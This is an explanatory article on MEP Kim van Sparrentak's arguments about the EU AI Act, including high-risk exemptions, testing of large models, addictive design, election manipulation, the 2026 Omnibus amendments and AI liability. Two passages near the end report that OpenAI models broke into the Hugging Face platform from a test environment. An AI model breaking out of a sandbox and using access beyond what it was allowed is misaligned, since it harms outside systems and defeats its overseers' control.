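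Van Sparrentak's example of successful lobbying is an exemption from the rules for high-risk systems, which she said had not been the intention and would not exist without the industry lobby. The Commission had proposed that every system for a listed use, such as hiring or education, should count as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares an assessment. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies and must document that decision. Software that puts CVs into a common format could qualify, but software that ranks the applicants could not, because it profiles people.

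The history of the filter only partly supports her. Companies did ask for it. Uber, for example, complained to the Commission about classifying all AI used in employment as high-risk. Negotiators also agreed in principle to the trilogue version despite a warning from Parliament's legal service that it left producers "wide room" to decide for themselves. But Parliament's position of June 2023 already allowed companies to notify the authorities that their systems posed no significant risk. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left group, attacked this in the June debate, saying that AI which helps decide on hiring or dismissal is always high-risk. If lobbying produced the filter, it had already succeeded in that position, which van Sparrentak helped negotiate and publicly welcomed. There is also a decent case for a filter, since a program that corrects spelling in job advertisements hardly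 needs the same controls as one that chooses whom to hire.

### Watered down and balanced

In the same interview, van Sparrentak called the result balanced and told most companies that they had little or nothing to fear. These statements are mostly consistent with her calling the Act watered down. That criticism compared the Act with a stricter law, while her reassurance was about ordinary business software, which Computable's readers work with. The Act could also be a fair compromise and still disappoint the Greens.

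Her argument that having many negotiators leads to a balanced result fits less well with her complaint that one interest had lobbied on an unprecedented scale, with some success. Adding negotiators doesn't correct for this lobbying if the same companies lobby all of them. The filter she regretted is also one reason fewer companies will face the high-risk duties, so it is part of the good news she was giving them.

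Her colleagues gave different accounts in the debate before the final vote, recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024). Petar Vitanov, the social democrats' shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee, also spoke of enormous corporate pressure but said Parliament had held its ground, and he criticised the Council for its lack of openness. Hahn agreed with van Sparrentak that the Act favoured Big Tech, but she blamed bureaucracy and unclear rules, which she thought large companies could bear more easily than small ones. Both explanations can be true, because a large company can gain from weak duties on its models and from paperwork that slows its smaller competitors.

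Van Sparrentak's view of Mistral changed quickly. In the interview she defended its lighter treatment because its models reached fewer people and could do less, and she said they would move to the stricter category if they grew. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in the company. "European regulators have been played," she said in RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*. She suspected that the talk of European champions had been a front for the American lobby. Computable reported that she wrote to the Commission to ask about the ethics rules for both companies' lobbying and about monopolies in AI. Benifei more mildly called Mistral's lobbying "legitimate but strong".

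The deal gave her good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft had directed Mistral's lobbying months earlier. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, many people involved in the Act noticed that the big companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making their case. We would also expect this if their interests simply coincided. Van Sparrentak wondered why a small European company would oppose rules for the large American systems, but Mistral may have hoped to build systems of that size itself.

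### "Fully tested before entering the EU"

According to the European Parliament's record of the debate on 12 March 2024, van Sparrentak called the Act a revolutionary step but said it should have made environmental standards legally binding and required developers to test every large language model and image generator, not just the biggest. The next day, in the Greens/EFA statement on the final vote, she said, less accurately than in her speech, that the largest models would "have to be fully tested before entering the EU".

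Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. Van Sparrentak said companies would have to be more open about training and energy use, but this applies mainly to what they tell regulators. The public gets the summary of the training content, while the energy figures are in documentation that authorities can see only on request.

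The testing duty is in Article 55 and covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or elementary calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would stay below the threshold if trained on 10 trillion tokens (about 6 × 10²⁴ operations) but cross it with 20 trillion (about 1.2 × 10²⁵). The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, for example because they have many users, according to its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

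Hacker wanted a threshold ten times lower than the Act's. In December 2023 he knew of only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models above the Act's threshold, and he considered the duties for all other models too weak. A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow, so van Sparrentak's objection that only the largest models must be tested should weaken over time, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

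The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* requires the provider to evaluate its own model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Hacker had recommended an outside tester, but the article doesn't require one. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Unlike the maker of a medicine, it doesn't need a regulator's approval before release. It decides for itself when it has tested enough, though the Commission may later disagree.

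"Before entering the EU" is partly right, because the duty to assess risks already covers a model's development. "Fully tested" overstates the law, which doesn't specify how much testing is enough and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice that companies may follow to show that they comply.

That code soon led to a new dispute. In March 2025 van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky, Hahn and other negotiators of the Act signed a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, protesting that the draft made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). They called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and said it had never been the intention of the trilogue. Their account of the intention is credible because the signatories came from the centre-right as well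 as the left and included Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council. The Act's wording is less clear than they claimed. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but limits such risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Someone who wanted a narrower code could argue that discrimination falls outside this definition because small models discriminate too.

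The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August, its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose a systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

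The office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and he urged the office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

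## What has she argued about addictive design and the 2026 changes to the AI Act?

The AI Act hardly regulates the algorithms that select what people see on social media. Parliament's 2023 position put the recommender systems of the largest platforms on the high-risk list, but the final Act left them off. Van Sparrentak addressed them through consumer law instead, in a report on addictive design that Parliament adopted on 12 December 2023, three days after the deal on the Act.

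### The addictive design report

Parliament passed her report by 545 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions. It was an own-initiative report, a resolution in which Parliament asks the Commission to act. Only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind, so the report was not binding.

Endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader would otherwise stop and decide whether to go on, and autoplay removes the same pause between videos. The report treated these features as a consumer protection problem rather than a failure of self-discipline. Parliament asked the Commission to ban the most harmful ones and to create a digital "right not to be disturbed", under which platforms would keep attention-seeking features off until the user turned them on.

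Van Sparrentak also wants to ban engagement-based recommender systems, which predict how likely a user is to click on each post, comment on it or keep watching, and show the highest-scoring posts first. EU law already obliges the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, but users have to choose it. In a November 2025 debate on minors, according to Partei des Fortschritts's copy of her speeches, she called for a ban on engagement-based systems for children and on harmful addictive design for everyone. She had gone further in March 2025, saying that if a cost-benefit analysis found that the platforms did more harm than good, "maybe they don't belong in the European Union".

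The Commission accepted much of the diagnosis. In July 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised action on addictive design, including infinite scroll, default autoplay and constant notifications. The Commission then planned to propose a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, in the last quarter of 2026. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's existing law on platforms. Still, three years after the vote, no EU law specifically bans infinite scroll or autoplay.

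### Do these systems harm health?

In February 2025 van Sparrentak said that one in four young people show signs of smartphone addiction, and listed depression, anxiety, poor sleep, self-harm and eye damage as possible consequences. Her figure is close to the median of about 23% across 41 studies in a 2019 review by Sohn and colleagues, which also found roughly three times the odds of depression among the young people affected. But the studies used questionnaires about problematic use, not clinical diagnoses, and most surveyed people only once. Depressed teenagers may turn to their phones more, so the studies can't show how much of the harm the phones cause.

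Experimental evidence of harm is more modest. Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants gained about an hour a day and became slightly happier. This is evidence of some harm, but the study tested a whole service rather than endless scroll, and adults rather than children. Her claim that inaction throws more young people into a mental health crisis every day is stronger than this evidence supports. Her case for regulation doesn't depend on that claim, though, because a feature that takes an hour a day people would rather have kept is a fair subject for consumer law even if it makes nobody ill.

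### Did TikTok decide the Romanian election?

She also argues that recommender systems let foreign governments manipulate elections. In December 2024 she described how this works. Someone posts an extreme or frightening message, bot accounts interact with it, the algorithm counts the clicks as popularity and spreads it further, and paid influencers who don't disclose the payment carry it to new audiences. She said pro-Russian forces and Călin Georgescu had "manipulated an entire election via TikTok" in this way.

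Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 with about 23%. The constitutional court annulled the vote after the government released intelligence documents describing coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. The evidence of manipulation is therefore strong, but it is less clear who paid for all of it. The Romanian outlet Snoop later reported that the governing National Liberals had funded one of the campaigns that ended up helping him.

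It is harder to show that TikTok changed the result, because nobody knows how many people would have voted for Georgescu without the campaign. When Romania repeated the election in May 2025 without him, George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41% in the first round but lost the second. His large first-round vote suggests that much of the discontent was real.

It is also uncertain whether her remedy would help. Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports her argument about addiction, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't measurably change, and they saw more content from untrustworthy sources. In a later experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts further down the feed for ten days, and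 users felt slightly warmer towards the other party. What the algorithm promotes seems to matter, but a simple ban on ranking by engagement may not be enough.

Van Sparrentak complained in November 2025 that a year had passed with "no action from the Commission against TikTok". In fact the Commission had opened formal proceedings over election risks on 17 December 2024, the day of her first speech on the matter. She could reasonably have complained that it had not yet reached a decision.

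### Her case against reopening the Act

By autumn 2025 the Commission was preparing to amend the AI Act. Van Sparrentak argued that the changes would benefit large American companies, not promising European ones, that Donald Trump would answer each concession with a new demand, and that clear rules encourage innovation. She had warned in October 2024 that last-minute reversals reward companies that ignore the rules over those that prepare for them.

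On 8 October 2025 she offered Parliament "a little fact check" to show that the Act leaves useful AI alone. Her first example was AI that detects diseases, which she said was "not covered by the AI Act". This is wrong for most software that doctors would use. Article 6(1), reproduced in the European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026), makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside conformity assessment. The medical devices regulation is one of those laws, and it generally requires such an assessment for software that informs a diagnosis. A program that looks for tumours on hospital scans is therefore legal, as she said, but high-risk.

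The mistake matters because manufacturers of such software must follow two sets of rules, and this overlap was one of industry's main arguments for changing the Act. Her other examples of permitted uses are more accurate. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which covers much of the search for new medicines, though not "innovation" in general. AI that reduces waste in a factory is usually not high-risk unless it is also a safety component.

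She was too confident about what the law forbids. Companion chatbots are legal, although the Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. She also said European rules did not allow Meta and LinkedIn to train AI on people's data by default, even if people could opt out. In May 2025, a German court had refused to stop Meta from doing this.

The Commission published its proposals on 19 November. Six days later, van Sparrentak told Parliament that Big Tech had popped champagne at its headquarters because a business model of "stealing" personal information to train AI would become legal. That charge concerned a data protection proposal separate from the AI Omnibus. She also said that the Commission was weakening the AI Act itself while chatbots were recommending suicide to children.

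### Why the Commission and industry wanted the change

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to work out what the Act means by, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy. A large company can more easily pay lawyers and engineers to do this than a small one.

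The second argument was that the AI Act overlapped with existing rules. A manufacturer of industrial robots, for example, already had to meet EU machinery rules, and the AI Act would have added its own requirements. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, said the changes would let companies "focus on building, not on paperwork" (The Next Web, *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*). Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right MEP who led the work in IMCO, has argued that Europe cannot shape global AI rules unless it also leads in developing AI.

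The missing standards were a good reason for some delay. They were a weaker reason for changing anything else in the Act.

### What van Sparrentak proposed

The Commission had proposed to abolish the public registration of systems that providers had exempted from the high-risk rules. In February 2026, Van Sparrentak and Gregorová tabled amendments for Greens/EFA to keep it. Members from the centre-right, the liberals, the social democrats, the Left and the far-right Patriots group asked for the same.

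They also opposed more testing of high-risk AI in real-world conditions and simpler paperwork for mid-sized companies. Their wording on technical documentation would even have removed the simplified form that the Act already allowed small companies to use. This may have been a drafting mistake, since another of their amendments kept lighter quality-management requirements for small companies. If they meant it, the change would have made the law harder to comply with for the companies van Sparrentak had told not to worry.

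Other members wanted to weaken the rule that a system in a listed high-risk area always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. Kokalari and Axel Voss proposed that it should count only if the profiling could materially influence the decision. A benefits agency could then have argued that its fraud-scoring system was not high-risk because a score merely prompted a review. The Next Web reported that the deal changed only the timing and paperwork of the main duties, so the proposal seems to have failed.

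### The "German EPP coup"

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Talks on 28–29 April broke down after about twelve hours over AI built into products that already had their own safety rules.

Van Sparrentak called the breakdown of the AI Omnibus negotiations "a German EPP coup together with the far right at the highest level" in Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026). The EPP is Parliament's centre-right group. Her party colleagues said the EPP had acted on orders from von der Leyen and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, to exempt German industry. They also said Virkkunen had proposed the two-week pause.

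"Coup" is too strong a word for a group seeking a majority. In the same press release, Gregorová also blamed part of the liberal group, Renew. The demand wasn't new either, since Svenja Hahn and six other liberals had openly proposed in February to take industrial AI out of the Act's high-risk rules where product law already covered it. Van Sparrentak's argument about timing was better. She warned of a "total legal vacuum of chaos" if the institutions missed the August deadline, because the original duties would then apply without standards.

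That warning also shows that her position had changed. She opposed reopening the Act at all in 2025, but by April 2026 she needed the amendment to pass quickly because companies had begun to rely on the delay.

### What the deal changed

The negotiators agreed in the early hours of 7 May.

| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, benefits and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
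| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | High-risk rules of the AI Act | Machinery rules |
| Systems that providers exempt themselves | Public registration | Public registration with less information |
| Mid-sized companies | No special relief | Simpler documentation and lower fees |
| Nudification tools | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

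Van Sparrentak mainly welcomed the ban. In January she had told Parliament about Roos, a 14-year-old whom a stranger had blackmailed with fake nude images. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had by then caused a scandal by producing such images. She asked Virkkunen to ban all AI that facilitates image-based sexual violence.

The Greens' amendment would have covered any system able to produce sexualised material of people and to make it easier to share without consent. Read literally, that included most general image generators. According to The Next Web, the final ban covers tools whose primary purpose is to undress people or show them in sexual scenes without consent, but exempts developers with effective safeguards. The exemption was meant for general-purpose models, so offering a general model without such safeguards can presumably still break the law.

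In Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026), van Sparrentak said by the end of the year everyone would be safe from nudifier apps "being widely available on the EU market". The ban should make such apps harder to find, but it won't remove copies people have already downloaded. The AI Act also doesn't apply to purely personal use, so police will need criminal law to act against someone who makes nudified images at home.

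She also said that industry exemptions would not take priority over safety, although her group conceded in the same statement that machinery had moved to separate rules. EDRi objects that those rules deal with physical safety, while AI in a machine can also set the pace of work and monitor the people who use it. This worry is only partly justified, because software that monitors workers' performance remains high-risk under the Act's employment category, but a manufacturer may avoid that label by describing the software as an efficiency tool.

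### Were impact assessments and explanations delayed?

Greens/EFA said that the fundamental rights impact assessment had been "left protected". It is still in the Act, but agencies and companies will almost certainly not have to carry it out until December 2027. The Commission proposed to delay the whole section on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which includes the duty in Article 27.

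The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in the chapter on monitoring and market surveillance, which the Commission did not propose to delay. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were delayed. An agency could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. A family with a high fraud score would probably have to go to court to find out whether it already has a right to an explanation.

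### The call to reject the deal

EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) asked Parliament and the Council to reject the agreement. It argued that the Commission had reopened the law without a proper impact assessment, and that companies would learn to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. It also criticised a wider permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Gregorová had proposed an amendment to keep the stricter conditions, which van Sparrentak did not sign.

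EDRi's point about delay is stronger than the sixteen-month wait suggests. Under the original Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A later start therefore probably leaves more private systems exempt for years. But rejecting the deal would have brought the duties into force within weeks, with no standards to follow, and left the EU without the new ban.

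Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, mostly from groups to the right of the EPP. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that those groups thought the simplification did not go far enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. The Left mostly voted against. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 35 Greens in favour, 2 against and 9 abstaining. Van Sparrentak probably voted in favour, since she had negotiated the deal and defended it in public. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June, and it entered into force in July.

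### Exploding phone chargers

In a debate on 22 October 2026, van Sparrentak addressed who should pay when AI causes harm. She said that when a phone charger explodes, people don't call it innovative; they call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported that members wanted the Commission to revive the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to help victims claim compensation, which the Commission had withdrawn in 2025. Van Sparrentak told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" Trump. Commissioner Jozef Síkela, who also spoke in the debate, blamed national governments, which he said had been reluctant to agree.

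Her comparison is partly out of date. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, and member states must apply them from 9 December 2026. If defective AI injures someone or destroys their property, the manufacturer will be liable much as the maker of the charger is. But those rules don't provide compensation for discrimination or a wrongly refused benefit. The withdrawn directive would have made such claims easier to prove, so the gap is largest for the harms a fundamental-rights approach focuses on.

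*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI. Product liability generally starts when a company puts a product on the market, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Kokalari replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" and that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The amendment Kokalari led through Parliament delays much of that rulebook until December 2027 or later.
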